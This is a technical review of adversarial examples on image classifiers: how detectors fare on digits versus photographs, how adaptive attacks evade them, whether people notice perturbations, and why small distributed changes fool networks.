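Squeezing images to two tones works for detecting altered digits but not altered photographs. Clean digits are already almost black and white, so squeezing them barely changes the classifier's output, and the detector can flag a difference of 0.0005. Squeezing also removes a change of 0.3, or 77 grey levels, from any pixel that starts below 0.2 or above 0.8. Squeezing a photograph to two tones per colour destroys so much of it that the classifier often changes its label even when nobody has altered the image. To avoid false alarms, the detector's threshold has to be almost 2, and then it catches next to nothing.

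For photographs, Xu and colleagues therefore combined a gentler reduction to five bits with both kinds of smoothing. The results come from about 50 test images per attack, so small differences between rates mean little.

An adaptive attacker can add the detector's sum to the search as a penalty. Xu and colleagues report that He and colleagues completely defeated one version of feature squeezing this way. Against the detector in the table, the same approach succeeded on 68% of digits when any wrong label would do and on 24% when the target was the least likely label. But many of the digits from successful attacks were heavily distorted, and almost no attack succeeded once Xu and colleagues limited the change to 0.3 per pixel. They did not run the adaptive attack on photographs, where small changes fool the classifier much more easily.

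### Image content as interference

A detector that reads only pixels has to separate the perturbation from the rest of the image. In a photograph, hair, grass and sensor noise also produce fine variation between neighbouring pixels. In *Spatial-Frequency Discriminability for Revealing Adversarial Perturbations*, Wang, Qi and colleagues (2023) compared detectors on several datasets and found that the accuracy of two fell by more than 10% from the digits of MNIST to the photographs of CIFAR-10. They attribute the fall to the photographs' richer content.

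Another test by Wang and colleagues supports this explanation. They trained their detector on portraits from a face dataset and tested it on ImageNet. It flagged 99.9% of the altered photographs, but its overall accuracy of 59% implies that it also flagged about 82% of the clean ones. A detector trained on ImageNet and tested on the same face dataset was right 99.8% of the time. Training on varied photographs evidently helps a detector avoid mistaking ordinary detail for an attack.

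Other comparisons also found that detectors do worse on photographs. *A general metric for identifying adversarial images* (2018) applied one detector to MNIST and CIFAR-10, with about 10% false alarms on each. The detector caught every attack on MNIST with a limit of at least 0.01, or 2.6 grey levels, but missed some on CIFAR-10. *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (2021), a review, reports an average detection rate of 82% on ImageNet for a detector based on local intrinsic dimensionality. According to the review, noise in the photographs makes clean and altered images harder to tell apart.

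These datasets differ in image size as well as content. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues, 2021) allows a comparison at equal size because it includes ImageNet photographs shrunk to the 32 by 32 pixels of CIFAR-10. The paper's detector uses a Fourier transform, which splits an image into wave patterns from coarse to fine, and learns which strengths of these patterns indicate an attack. It can be applied to either the image or the classifier's inner layers.

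The attack was AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. The figures below are F1 scores, which combine the detection rate with the share of flagged images that are adversarial. Random guessing gives a score of about 50.

| Detector examines | Largest change | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet at 32 × 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 8 grey levels | 96 | 80 |
| Pixels | 2 grey levels | 82 | 56 |
| Inner layers | 8 grey levels | 97 | 99.7 |
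| Inner layers | 2 grey levels | 79 | 94 |

When the detector used only pixels, perturbations were harder to detect in the more varied ImageNet photographs, even when the images were the same size. When it used the classifier's inner layers, ImageNet was the easier of the two datasets. Complex content can therefore hide a perturbation from a detector that uses only pixels without hiding its effect on the classifier.

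The detector did better on larger images. Against an attack that repeats the fast gradient sign step, its pixel-based score on ImageNet rose from 79 at 32 by 32 pixels to 84 at 64 by 64 and 91 at 128 by 128. So the number of pixels cannot be what makes photographs difficult for this detector.

### Are smaller changes easier to flag?

A perturbation that barely succeeds leaves the image close to a decision boundary, where a small disturbance can restore the original label. In the earlier four-pixel example, changing each pixel by one grey level lowered the score from 4 to 0, just enough for the label "right". Brightening one of the left pixels by one level restores the label "left". The same disturbance does not change the label of the clean image. It also would not restore the label if the attack had lowered the score to −20, but that attack would have to change each pixel by six levels.

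Li and Li's other detector blurs each image by replacing every pixel with the average of the 3 by 3 window around it. The blur removed the wrong label from 80% of Carlini and Wagner's barely successful examples. High-confidence examples kept the wrong label only when their distortion was about three times as large. An attacker who knows about the blur can treat it as an extra layer of the classifier when searching for an example, and then needs no additional distortion.

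A detector called A²D attacks each incoming image and measures how easily its label changes. *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that one version of A²D had a detection accuracy of 77.5% on CIFAR-10.

Feature squeezing also seems at first to detect small perturbations better than large ones. On CIFAR-10, the best combination of squeezers caught all examples from Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack but only 21% of those from the fast gradient sign method, whose perturbations were more than twice as long. Xu and colleagues suspect that the larger perturbations explain the lower detection rate.

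Their figures only partly fit this. DeepFool made the smallest changes, and the detector caught 77% of them. The repeated fast gradient sign attack made slightly smaller changes than Carlini and Wagner's L-infinity attack, but the detector caught 55% of the former and at least 98% of the latter. The size of a perturbation doesn't show how far it has moved the image past the decision boundary, or how confident the classifier is in the wrong label.

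Detectors that look for traces of an attack usually do better when the change is larger. Lorenz and colleagues measured a pixel-based detector's score against AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, and it fell from 96 to 92, 82 and 70 as the limit on the change fell from 8 grey levels to 4, 2 and 1. *Detecting Adversarial Perturbations with Saliency* (2018) found that detectors trained on small perturbations generally also worked on larger ones, but not the other way round.

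The two types of detector therefore miss different attacks. Feature squeezing caught every example from Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack on CIFAR-10, but the Fourier detector did about as well as guessing against that attack. A small perturbation leaves a faint trace but may produce an unstable label, and enlarging it can make the label stable but also makes the trace clearer. Using both kinds of detector makes evasion harder, but an adaptive attack can search for a perturbation that evades both.

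A good detector can catch attacks that leave only faint traces. *Adversarial Examples are Misaligned in Diffusion Model Manifolds* (2024) describes a detector that uses a diffusion model, a type of network that generates images. On ImageNet images changed by at most one grey level, it caught 95% of attacks at 224 by 224 pixels, with a false alarm rate of 8.7%, and 98.5% at 512 by 512, with a false alarm rate of 2.6%.

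### Detectors in 2025 and 2026

Detectors now work well on photographs when the attack isn't designed to evade them. *GradID* (2025), which analyses the classifier's gradients, caught at least 92.7% of the examples from each attack tested on CIFAR-10. A detector in *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) was typically 98% to 99% accurate across six attacks on ImageNet.

Some detectors also recognise attacks they were not trained on. *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (2026) trained a detector on a single attack and found that it performed strongly against four others on CIFAR-10, STL-10 and Tiny-ImageNet.

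Attacks that target the detector remain much harder to catch. In *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) attacked four common types of detector with changes of up to 8 grey levels. They report the AUC, which is the chance that a detector rates a random adversarial image as more suspicious than a random clean one. Guessing gives 50%. On CIFAR-10, the four detectors had AUCs between 0.6% and 3%, so they almost always rated the adversarial photographs as less suspicious than clean ones.

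Their own detector is a second classifier, the verifier, which starts as a copy of the original. They train it to recover the correct label under attacks designed to fool both networks. If the verifier gives a low probability to the label the original classifier chose, the system flags the image. In one comparison, omitting this training lowered the AUC from 82% to 1%.

| Dataset | AUC under adaptive attack | Caught at 5% false alarms |
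|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 79% | 39% |
| SVHN (photographs of house numbers) | 81% | 42% |
| STL-10 (larger photographs) | 80% | 47% |

The verifier performed barely better on SVHN than on CIFAR-10, although SVHN shows digits. These digits come from street photographs with colours and backgrounds, so they lack MNIST's blank borders and nearly pure black and white.

The verifier's protection also depends on how the attacker measures the change. When Vashagh and Razavi-Far limited the L2 distance to 3.0 instead, the verifier caught 2.7% of attacks on CIFAR-10 and 62% on STL-10. Image size may explain part of the difference, since this distance is an RMS change of 13.8 grey levels in a CIFAR-10 image but only 4.6 in an STL-10 image of 96 by 96 pixels.

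A defender can get more information by testing several images together. In 2017, Carlini and Wagner tried a statistical test that compares a batch of suspect images with a batch of clean ones, and it failed on CIFAR-10 even with 10,000 photographs. *USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) instead compares the activity in one of the classifier's last layers, measuring how widely it varies across the batch and how much adding random noise to each image changes it.

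With changes of up to 4 grey levels and a false-alarm rate of about 5%, their test flagged every batch of ten non-adaptive CIFAR-10 attacks. When the attacks were adaptive, meaning that they also targeted the test, it flagged 82% of batches of ten and 99.8% of batches of 20. The spread of activity was easy to disguise. Used alone, it caught every non-adaptive batch of ten but only 19% of the adaptive ones. The response to noise caught 49% of the non-adaptive batches and still caught 39% of the adaptive ones.

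An attacker can also hide adversarial images among those of ordinary users. When 80% of a batch of 50 images was clean, the combined test flagged the batch only 35% of the time, even without an adaptive attack. The test doesn't identify which images in a flagged batch are adversarial, and Zhou and colleagues note that a harmless change in the kind of photographs people submit can also cause it to flag a batch.

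## Why texture hides changes from people

Detail in a photograph makes small changes harder for people to see, just as it interferes with detectors that use only pixels. Faint grain is easy to see against a clear sky but disappears on gravel, because the stones already vary more than the grain does. This effect, called visual masking, could explain why attacks begin to show on digits, which have blank backgrounds, but stay invisible on photographs. The explanation holds only if people find a change of a given size harder to see in a photograph than in a digit.

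### What makes a change visible

Texture is only one influence on the threshold. *GreedyFool* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) describes an attack designed around the limits of human vision, drawing on surrounding brightness, the Weber–Fechner law and colour.

Under Weber's law, the smallest noticeable difference is a fixed fraction of the starting intensity. If a lamp at 100 units must rise by 2 before people notice, a lamp at 200 must rise by 4. Fechner inferred that perceived intensity grows with the logarithm of physical intensity, so equal physical steps look smaller as the light gets stronger.

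People are most sensitive to green and least to blue. A common rule for converting colour to grey weights green at 0.587, red at 0.299 and blue at 0.114, so a change of 10 levels in blue alone shifts the grey value by about 1 level.

The fineness of the pattern also matters. Vision researchers measure it in cycles per degree, the number of light–dark repetitions within one degree of the visual field. People see patterns of roughly 2 to 5 cycles per degree best and need far more contrast to see very fine ones. Masking tends to be strongest when the texture and the perturbation are about equally fine, so broad stripes do little to hide noise that varies from pixel to pixel.

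Fineness in this sense depends on the screen and the viewer's distance from it. If the pixels are 0.25 millimetres wide and the viewer is 60 centimetres away, a perturbation that alternates from one pixel to the next has about 21 cycles per degree, which is hard to see. If software enlarges the image tenfold, the same perturbation has about 2 cycles per degree and is much easier to see. An MNIST digit at its original size would be only 7 millimetres wide on this screen, so anyone inspecting it will probably enlarge it. A threshold in grey levels therefore means little unless the size of the image on the screen is also given.

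### Brightness alone would favour digits

Liu and colleagues take from earlier work a formula for the just-noticeable distortion, the smallest change that people can see around a given pixel. It depends on B, the highest brightness among the pixel and its eight neighbours:

threshold = 17 · (1 − √(B/127)) + 3, if B is at most 127

threshold = 3 · (B − 127)/128 + 3, if B is higher

| Highest brightness nearby (B) | Smallest visible change (grey levels) |
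|---|---|
| 0 (black) | 20 |
| 32 | 11.5 |
| 64 | 7.9 |
| 127 (mid-grey) | 3 |
| 191 | 4.5 |
| 255 (white) | 6 |

Changes can thus be nearly seven times as large on a black background as on a mid-grey one before people notice them. This is at least partly because a screen's light output is roughly proportional to the grey level raised to the power of 2.2. Raising a pixel from 0 to 20 adds only about 0.4% of the screen's maximum light, while raising one from 127 to 130 adds about 1.1%.

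In the 2017 experiments, evading a detector took an RMS change of up to 35 grey levels on digits and 5 on photographs. The change on digits is 1.75 times the visibility threshold on black, and the change on photographs is 1.7 times the threshold at mid-grey. If visibility depended only on brightness, both changes would have been about equally easy to see, but Carlini and Wagner noticed only the one on digits.

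The background's blackness therefore can't be what makes changes to digits visible. Its uniformity is a better candidate, because a blank background has no variation to mask a perturbation.

This argument for texture depends on the larger of the two available figures for photographs. An earlier version of the 2017 paper implied a change of about 1.5 levels, which is half the mid-grey threshold. The brightness formula already predicts that nobody would see a change that small, so texture isn't needed to explain it. The threshold is also lowest at mid-grey. In a darker part of a photograph, where B is 64, even a change of 5 levels would stay below the threshold.

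The comparison is also rough because the formula describes the surroundings of one pixel, while an RMS figure covers a whole image. The tolerance of 20 also applies only away from the digit. B is the highest brightness in the window, so a black pixel beside a white stroke has a threshold of 6.

In a colour image, changes to a pixel's red, green and blue values partly cancel out in brightness. If the changes are independent, an RMS change of 5 levels per value shifts the grey value by only about 3.3 levels. An image of a digit has one value per pixel, so the full change shows up in brightness.

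### Measuring texture

Liu and colleagues account for texture by dividing the perceived strength of a change by the standard deviation of the nine pixel values in a 3 by 3 window. If five of the values are 100 and four are 140, the standard deviation is about 20. If five are 118 and four are 122, it is about 2, so the same change counts as ten times as visible.

In one example photograph, a 3 by 3 block changed by 100 grey levels is easy to spot in a smooth part of the picture and hard to find in a textured part.

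The standard deviation is zero on a blank background, so the measure involves dividing by zero over much of an MNIST image. Adding a small constant would avoid the error, but changes there would still score as extremely visible. Liu and colleagues ran their experiments on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Their illustration and measure make masking plausible, but a test with viewers is needed to show how much it matters in an actual attack.

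### Moving an attack into busy regions

Göpfert, Artelt and colleagues (2020) noticed that adversarial attacks leave visible patterns mainly in uniform regions of an image. In *Adversarial attacks hidden in plain sight*, they tested the hypothesis that people would struggle to see the same kind of change in complex regions.

They started from the basic iterative method, which repeats the fast gradient sign step until the network reports the target label with the desired certainty. This normally changes every pixel by the same amount at each step. Their version gives each pixel its own strength between 0 and 1:

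new value = old value − ε · strength · sign(gradient)

The minus sign appears because the gradient here is that of the error relative to the target label, which the attacker wants to reduce.

An attack can skip parts of an image because a convolutional network responds more to how strongly a feature appears than to exactly where it appears. Göpfert and colleagues used blotches of random noise to vary an attack's strength across an image. With an average strength of 0.43, the attack needed 14 steps to make a network classify the image as a slug with more than 99% confidence, and with an average of 0.04 it needed 86. When an attack is confined to parts of an image, the pixels there therefore have to change more.

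To find the busy regions, they computed the entropy of the grey values around each pixel:

entropy = −(sum of p · log p over all grey values)

Here p is the share of nearby pixels with a given grey value. A flat patch has only one grey value, so p = 1 and the entropy is 0. A patch that is half black and half white has an entropy of 1 bit, with base-2 logarithms. In their test with viewers, Göpfert and colleagues attacked only pixels with entropy above 4.2.

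By this measure, a handwritten digit has almost no areas that could hide a change. To reach 4.2 bits, a patch needs at least 19 different grey values in fairly equal proportions. A patch at the edge of a stroke might be half black and a quarter white, with the remaining quarter divided equally among 16 greys. Its entropy would be only 2.5 bits, and the blank areas around the digit have zero entropy.

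The test used 80 ImageNet photographs, four for each of 20 labels. Göpfert and colleagues made two altered versions of each photograph, one with the ordinary attack and one with the entropy-based attack. Both versions made the Inception v3 network 99% certain of the same wrong label. They then paired every original with itself and with each of its two altered versions, which gave 240 pairs. Each of 35 participants saw all the pairs in random order. The two images in a pair appeared side by side for five seconds, and the participant answered "identical" or "different".

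When the two images were identical, people almost always said so. On average, they also answered "identical" for less than half of the pairs with the ordinary attack and more than half of the pairs with the entropy-based one. The difference was about 2.3 standard deviations, which is very large for this kind of experiment.

Göpfert and colleagues conclude that people do not perceive the entropy-based examples as different from the originals. But participants in their study answered "identical" significantly less often for those pairs than for truly identical ones, so they did notice some of the changes. Göpfert and colleagues also mention faint marks around pronounced edges. Edges have high entropy, so the attack places changes around them even when the area beside them is smooth.

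This is good evidence that the location of a change within a photograph affects whether people see it. It doesn't completely isolate the effect of texture, because the entropy-based attack also left part of each picture untouched. A control attack on a random region of the same size would show how much of the benefit comes from altering less of the image. Göpfert and colleagues also compared regions within photographs, so their results don't show how a photograph compares with a digit.

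### What people notice in photographs

Other researchers have measured how often people notice attacks of a fixed size. The last three columns of the table show the share of altered images that people identified when the largest change to any value was 4, 8 or 16 grey levels.

| Test | Viewers | Presentation | 4 levels | 8 levels | 16 levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds (2025) | 330 | one image at a time | most | over 80% | |
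| Faces (2025) | 26 | side by side | 35% | 61% | 88% |
| Attack on vision-language models (2026) | 10 groups | one image at a time | | 27% | 42% |

The bird photographs come from *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (Redgrave and Czajka, 2025). Redgrave and Czajka recruited 330 people online and showed each of them 50 pictures, made up of ten bird photographs in five versions each, one clean and four altered by at most 1, 2, 4 or 8 grey levels. Beforehand, participants saw one clean picture next to a strongly altered one, and another next to a barely altered one.

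People almost always missed the smallest changes. They identified most of the pictures altered by 4 levels and more than 80% of those altered by 8. Redgrave and Czajka suggest that attacks at 8 levels may be too easy to notice to count as truly successful.

They also attacked classifiers on the same collection of bird photographs. Changes of at most one grey level cut the accuracy of an ordinary ResNet-50 from 74% to 0.15%. So for nearly all of these photographs, a change that people almost always miss is enough to fool the network.

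Adversarial training narrows that gap. With one form of it, the ResNet-50 correctly classified 53% of clean bird photographs, and 21% when the attack could change each value by up to 4 levels. Fooling it on that 21% takes larger changes, which most people in the survey could spot. The training greatly lowers accuracy on clean images, but the result shows that a better-defended classifier can force an attack to make visible changes in photographs too.

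The threshold seems to be higher in the face test. In *An h-Space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-Shot Personalization*, Xu, Kamath and colleagues (2025) alter portraits to prevent anyone from using them to train an image generator to depict that person. For each limit on the change, 26 volunteers saw 30 pairs of an original and its altered version, and answered that the first image was altered, that the second was, or that the two were the same.

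At a limit of 4 levels, 35% of the answers were correct, close to the 33% expected from random guessing among three options. Xu, Kamath and colleagues conclude that people could not distinguish the images, but the score alone does not establish this. The two images differed in every pair, so "the same" was always wrong, and someone who chose it whenever they saw no difference would score 0% if the changes were invisible. If everyone answered that way, 35% would mean that people saw the change in about a third of the pairs. To tell which explanation is right, we would need to know how many of the errors were "the same" and how many were guesses at the wrong image.

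The changes may also have been much smaller than the limit allowed. For one version of the attack at 4 levels, the paper's peak signal-to-noise ratio, a logarithmic measure of the RMS change, corresponds to only about a quarter of a grey level. If that figure also applies to the faces in the test, it would help explain why people found the changes hard to see.

Detection rates in the third test, from *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, look low compared with those in the survey of birds. However, participants were also very reluctant to call a clean image altered. They did so for 6.9% of the clean images in the first case and 2% in the second.

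A small study by Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Transfer Attack*, had very different results. Eight people saw images one at a time and judged whether each was original or modified, so guessing would be right half the time. The images came from a pool of 50 clean photographs and 50 altered by each of four attacks. Participants recognised 88.5% of the images from one conventional attack as modified, and 80.8% of those from another.

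They also recognised 81% of the images from the paper's own attack. This attack changes a compressed version of the photograph and then decodes it, so its perturbations are smoother and coarser than those of conventional attacks. It is penalised for changing values by more than 16 grey levels but can still do so. The reported image quality corresponds to an RMS change of nearly 20 levels, so many values must have changed by more than 16. Compressing and decoding a photograph without any attack already changes it by about 13 levels.

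The fourth attack, DiffAttack, uses an image generator to make its changes look natural, and people recognised only 43% of its images. When the attackers used a ResNet-50 to create the images, DiffAttack fooled the tested networks 51% of the time on average, compared with 90% for the paper's own attack.

### Why the tests disagree

At 8 grey levels, the share of altered images that people spotted ranges from 27% to over 80%. People spotted a smaller share in the face test than in the bird survey, even though the face test showed images side by side, which should make changes easier to see. The bird survey also helped participants by showing each bird in five versions, so anyone who remembered a cleaner version could compare the two.

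People's expectations also differed, because four out of five pictures in the bird survey were altered, compared with half in the test of the attack on vision-language models. People who frequently see altered images tend to say "altered" more often, which raises both the share of altered images they catch and the number of false alarms. Someone who called every picture in the survey altered would have been right 80% of the time.

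Signal detection theory separates people's ability to tell clean and altered images apart from their willingness to say "altered". It is used to estimate how often people would be right if they were equally likely to call a clean image altered and an altered image clean. The last column below gives this estimate for the pooled percentages, assuming that people's impressions of clean and altered images vary equally and follow a bell curve. M-Attack-V2 is the attack on vision-language models, and Shaar and colleagues tested the other four.

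| Attack | Altered images flagged | Clean images flagged | Estimated accuracy without bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-Attack-V2, 8 levels | 27% | 7% | 67% |
| M-Attack-V2, 16 levels | 42% | 2% | 82% |
| DiffAttack | 43% | 8.5% | 73% |
| Latent Transfer Attack | 81% | 8.5% | 87% |
| GI-FGSM (conventional) | 81% | 8.5% | 87% |
| P2FA (conventional) | 88.5% | 8.5% | 90% |

People flagged 42% of the M-Attack-V2 images at 16 levels and 81% of the GI-FGSM images, but the estimated accuracies are much closer, at 82% and 87%. So the 58% of altered M-Attack-V2 images that "passed" as clean reflect people's caution about flagging images as much as their ability to see the changes.

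Some of the remaining difference comes from the attack itself. In the earlier comparison of four attacks with a limit of 16 levels, people picked out images from AnyAttack most often, then those from SSA-CWA, and least often those from two versions of M-Attack. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* also gives the average (RMS) size of the changes as about 14.5 grey levels for AnyAttack, 15.5 for SSA-CWA and 9 to 11 for M-Attack. The M-Attack images were therefore harder to spot partly because they had changed less. But SSA-CWA made larger changes than AnyAttack and people still picked out fewer of its images, so its pattern must be harder to see.

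Perturbations may also be hard to hide in bird photographs, since many show a bird against smooth sky, water or blurred leaves. If masking works as Göpfert and colleagues suppose, these backgrounds should expose changes that a busy street scene would hide. Someone could test this by sorting the survey's photographs by texture and comparing the detection rates.

Software measures of image similarity can't replace human viewers in judging whether a change is visible. Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *RAID*, computed two such measures for a large collection of adversarial images. SSIM compares local brightness, contrast and structure, and equals 1 for identical images. It averaged 0.85 at a limit of 8 levels, 0.63 at 16 and 0.47 at 32. LPIPS compares a neural network's responses to the two images and increases as those responses diverge. At the same limits, it rose from 0.09 to 0.24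 and then 0.40. Eddoubi and colleagues deliberately avoid calling the changes imperceptible, because low measured distortion does not show that a change is invisible.

Testing whether people notice a change also doesn't show whether it influences them. Göpfert and colleagues cite the experiment by Elsayed and colleagues as evidence that some attacks worsen the decisions of people who have little time to look. Those perturbations were noticeable, so the experiment doesn't show whether an unnoticed change can do the same. To find out, an experimenter could ask people to choose between two labels for an image that looks unaltered to them, and check whether their choices lean towards the attacker's label.

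### Comparing digits with photographs

None of these tests with viewers included MNIST digits, so they cover only photographs. Still, their results are some evidence against the idea that photographs hide changes much better than digits do. The M-Attack-V2 images had an RMS change of about 6 grey levels at the limit of 8 and about 11 at the limit of 16. People could tell them from clean photographs better than chance at the lower limit and quite well at the higher one. For digits, Carlini and Wagner thought that people would only begin to notice a change at about 35 levels.

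Taken at face value, these numbers imply a higher visibility threshold on digits than on photographs. That is the opposite of what masking predicts and closer to what the brightness formula predicts. But the numbers come from very different procedures. The participants knew some images were altered and searched for signs of it, while Carlini and Wagner looked at a figure of their own samples. The photographs were also larger than CIFAR-10 thumbnails, and the attacks left different patterns.

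Masking can therefore make some changes to a photograph harder to see than others, even if changes to photographs are not harder to see overall than changes to digits. The small size of the attacks on photographs remains a safer explanation for the 2017 observation. When these attacks did not have to evade a detector, their changes stayed below even the lowest threshold in the brightness formula, so texture was not needed to hide them.

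A direct test would show the same people digits and photographs, displayed with pixels of the same size and altered by the same perturbation. The experimenters would increase the perturbation until people noticed it, and include clean images to correct for guessing. They would also show digits on textured backgrounds and photographs of plain surfaces, to separate the effect of texture from that of brightness and subject matter.

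## Many tiny changes that add up

In the 2017 experiments, Carlini and Wagner fooled a classifier of CIFAR-10 photographs with an average RMS change of less than one grey level, compared with 19 levels for digits. Changing a single pixel by one level would almost never change the classifier's answer. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed in 2014 that such faint changes work because an image has so many pixels. Changing each pixel slightly shifts the classifier's score a little, and the attacker can choose the changes so that all the shifts add up. Photographs usually have more pixel values than digits, so this could also explain why they are easier to attack. But the extra pixels may strengthen the evidence for the correct label as much as they strengthen the attack.

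### The argument for a weighted sum

Goodfellow and colleagues note that an 8-bit image file cannot record a difference smaller than one grey level, so a classifier's output should not change when every value changes by less than that. They therefore limit the L-infinity distance to a small number ε.

They then consider a classifier whose score is a weighted sum of the pixel values, like the one in the four-pixel example:

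w · (x + δ) = w · x + w · δ

Here w is the list of weights, x the clean image and δ the perturbation, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. The perturbation simply adds its own weighted sum to the clean score. To raise the score as far as possible, the attacker adds ε to every pixel with a positive weight and subtracts ε from every pixel with a negative one. All the products are then positive, which gives

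shift in score = ε · m · n

where m is the average size of a weight, ignoring its sign, and n is the number of pixel values. The limit ε stays the same for images of any size, but the shift grows in proportion to n.

Suppose that m is 0.01 and ε is one grey level, or 0.0039. The shift is then 0.03 for a digit with 784 values and 5.9 for a colour photograph with 150,528 values. If the attacker needs a shift of 3 to change the label, every pixel of the digit must change by about 98 grey levels, while each value in the photograph must change by only about half a level.

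The total shift depends on the direction of each change. If the attacker picked the signs at random, most of the effects would cancel, and with weights of similar size the total would typically be about ε · m · √n. That is 28 times smaller than the coordinated shift for the digit and 388 times smaller for the photograph. A classifier can therefore withstand heavy random noise but still misclassify an image after a much fainter deliberate change. Goodfellow and colleagues call this "accidental steganography", because the classifier responds to a faint signal that matches its weights even when the image contains much stronger ones.

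The last premise is that neural networks are close enough to linear for tiny changes to add up in them too. Nearly linear networks are easier to train, so engineers build networks from parts such as the ReLU, which leaves positive inputs unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. When Goodfellow and colleagues moved an image of a 4 along the fast gradient sign direction, the network's raw scores changed almost linearly.

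They also argue that the success of the fast gradient sign method supports this premise, since its single step would be the best possible attack on a truly linear score. On MNIST, steps of 0.25 (64 grey levels) had these effects:

- A linear classifier that separates 3s from 7s went from 1.6% errors to 99%.
- A linear classifier for all ten digits reached 99.9% errors.
- A neural network reached 89.4% errors, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong labels.

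An adversarial change of about a fifth of the standard deviation of the preprocessed pixel values made a convolutional network misclassify 87% of CIFAR-10 images.

Radial basis function networks are a less linear type of classifier, and their units respond strongly only to inputs near a stored pattern. One such network got 55% of the altered digits wrong, but its average confidence in those mistakes was only 1.2%.

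The digit results do not fit the first premise, because a change of 64 grey levels is far larger than the precision of the file. Goodfellow and colleagues justify it on the grounds that the pixels of a digit are nearly all black or white, so people can still read the altered image easily. But an image can be easy to read and still look altered. We also can't tell from the formula alone how large a change is needed to fool a given classifier.

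### The clean score can grow too

In the calculation above, the attacker needed a shift of 3 for both images. Tanay and Griffin (2016) object in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* that the clean score is also a sum over all the pixels. If the weights and pixel values keep the same distribution as the image grows, the clean score rises in proportion to n, just as the shift from a given change per pixel does. The attacker therefore needs the same change per pixel at any image size.

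Suppose we replace each pixel in the four-pixel example with a 2 by 2 block of identical copies and keep the same weights. The clean score rises from 4 to 16, and changing all 16 pixels by one grey level shifts it by 16, so the attacker still needs exactly one level per pixel. The L2 distance doubles from 2 to 4, but only because there are more pixels to change.

Tanay and Griffin tested their objection on handwritten 3s and 7s. They enlarged the digits from 28 by 28 pixels to 200 by 200 by interpolation, and added a little random noise at both sizes. For each size they trained a linear support vector machine, a classifier that separates two classes with a flat boundary placed to leave the widest gap between them. Both classifiers had an error rate of 2.7%. The table shows how far the digits had to move before each classifier mislabeled 99% of them.

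| Image size | Pixels | L2 distance | RMS change (grey levels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 × 28 | 784 | 4.6 | 42 |
| 200 × 200 | 40,000 | about 31 | about 40 |

The number of pixels grew 51-fold, but the RMS change stayed almost the same, and Tanay and Griffin judged the perturbations just as visible at both sizes. The RMS change would have fallen below one grey level if the clean score had stayed the same while the shift grew in proportion to the number of pixels. The L2 distance grew roughly in step with the width of the image, because the change per pixel was nearly constant. The two sets of weights also looked alike, so the larger classifier was essentially an enlarged copy of the smaller one.

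They also built a classification problem in which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples. The left half of each 100 by 100 pixel image is random noise, and the right half is entirely black in one class and entirely white in the other. After training on 5,000 images of each class, a support vector machine had weights near zero for the left half and nearly equal weights for the right half.

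With weights of exactly 0 and 1, a black right half scores 0, a white one scores 5,000, and the boundary lies at 2,500. To reach the boundary from black, an attacker must raise each of the 5,000 pixels on the right by 0.5, or about 128 grey levels. The right half is then mid-grey, so people would also place the image between the two classes. Raising the pixels twice as far turns the right half white, which makes the image a genuine member of the other class. The formula for the shift still holds, but 5,000 pixels also support the correct label.

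Tanay and Griffin then replaced 5% of the images with pure noise, which no classifier can label correctly more than half the time. When they trained the classifier with suitable regularisation, a penalty that discourages it from fitting every training image exactly, its weights hardly changed. Without regularisation, the classifier fitted even the noise images perfectly, and faint, noise-like perturbations could change its labels. Tanay and Griffin attribute this to a tilting of the decision boundary. The classifier was linear and had 10,000 inputs both times, so neither its linearity nor its number of inputs can have caused the difference.

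The perturbations that fool linear classifiers on digits also look different from those that fool networks on photographs. Goodfellow and colleagues thought people would not recognise that the perturbation for 3s and 7s was related to those digits. Tanay and Griffin disagree, and think it looks like the average 3 minus the average 7. It has broad light and dark areas, whereas the perturbation in the panda photograph is fine-grained and looks like noise. The linear argument therefore does not explain why a deep network responds to such fine patterns.

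### Why random weights produce a square-root law

With more inputs, the clean score doesn't always grow as fast as the change an attack can make to it. If the weights are unrelated to the image, the products in w · x have mixed signs and mostly cancel. According to the textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024), a small perturbation can fool a linear classifier if the clean score is small compared with the Euclidean length of the weights. Randomly chosen weights usually meet this condition when there are many inputs.

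In *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2019) agree with Goodfellow and colleagues that larger inputs, such as larger images, make networks easier to attack, but they correct the rate. Networks start training with random weights, and a unit with more inputs usually starts with smaller ones, so the effect grows with the square root of the number of inputs.

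Engineers shrink the weights so that signals stay about the same size as they pass through the layers. If a unit adds up d inputs with independent random weights, the variance of the sum is proportional to d times the variance of one weight. To keep the sum steady, the variance of each weight must be proportional to 1/d, so a typical weight is about 1/√d.

For a single unit connected directly to the pixels, the largest possible shift is ε times the sum of the absolute weights. There are d weights of about 1/√d each, so the sum is roughly √d, which is about 28 for a digit and 388 for a large photograph, ignoring a constant factor. The clean score is about the same size for both images because the starting weights were scaled to keep it that way.

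In a deep network, the gradient of the score takes the place of the weights. Changing each pixel by up to a small ε can shift the score by about ε times the gradient's L1 norm, which is the sum of the absolute values of its entries. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that this norm grows as √d at the start of training in networks with any number of ordinary or convolutional layers.

In the proof, the score's sensitivity to a pixel is the sum, over all active routes from that pixel to the output, of the product of the weights along each route. Suppose there is one hidden layer with h units, so that each pixel has h routes to the output. On average, the squared product along one route is proportional to (1/d) · (1/h). Products from different routes are uncorrelated, so their average squares add up to a total proportional to h · (1/d) · (1/h) = 1/d, and the width of the hidden layer cancels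 out. The same happens with further layers, so the score's sensitivity to each pixel is typically about 1/√d, whatever the depth and width of the network.

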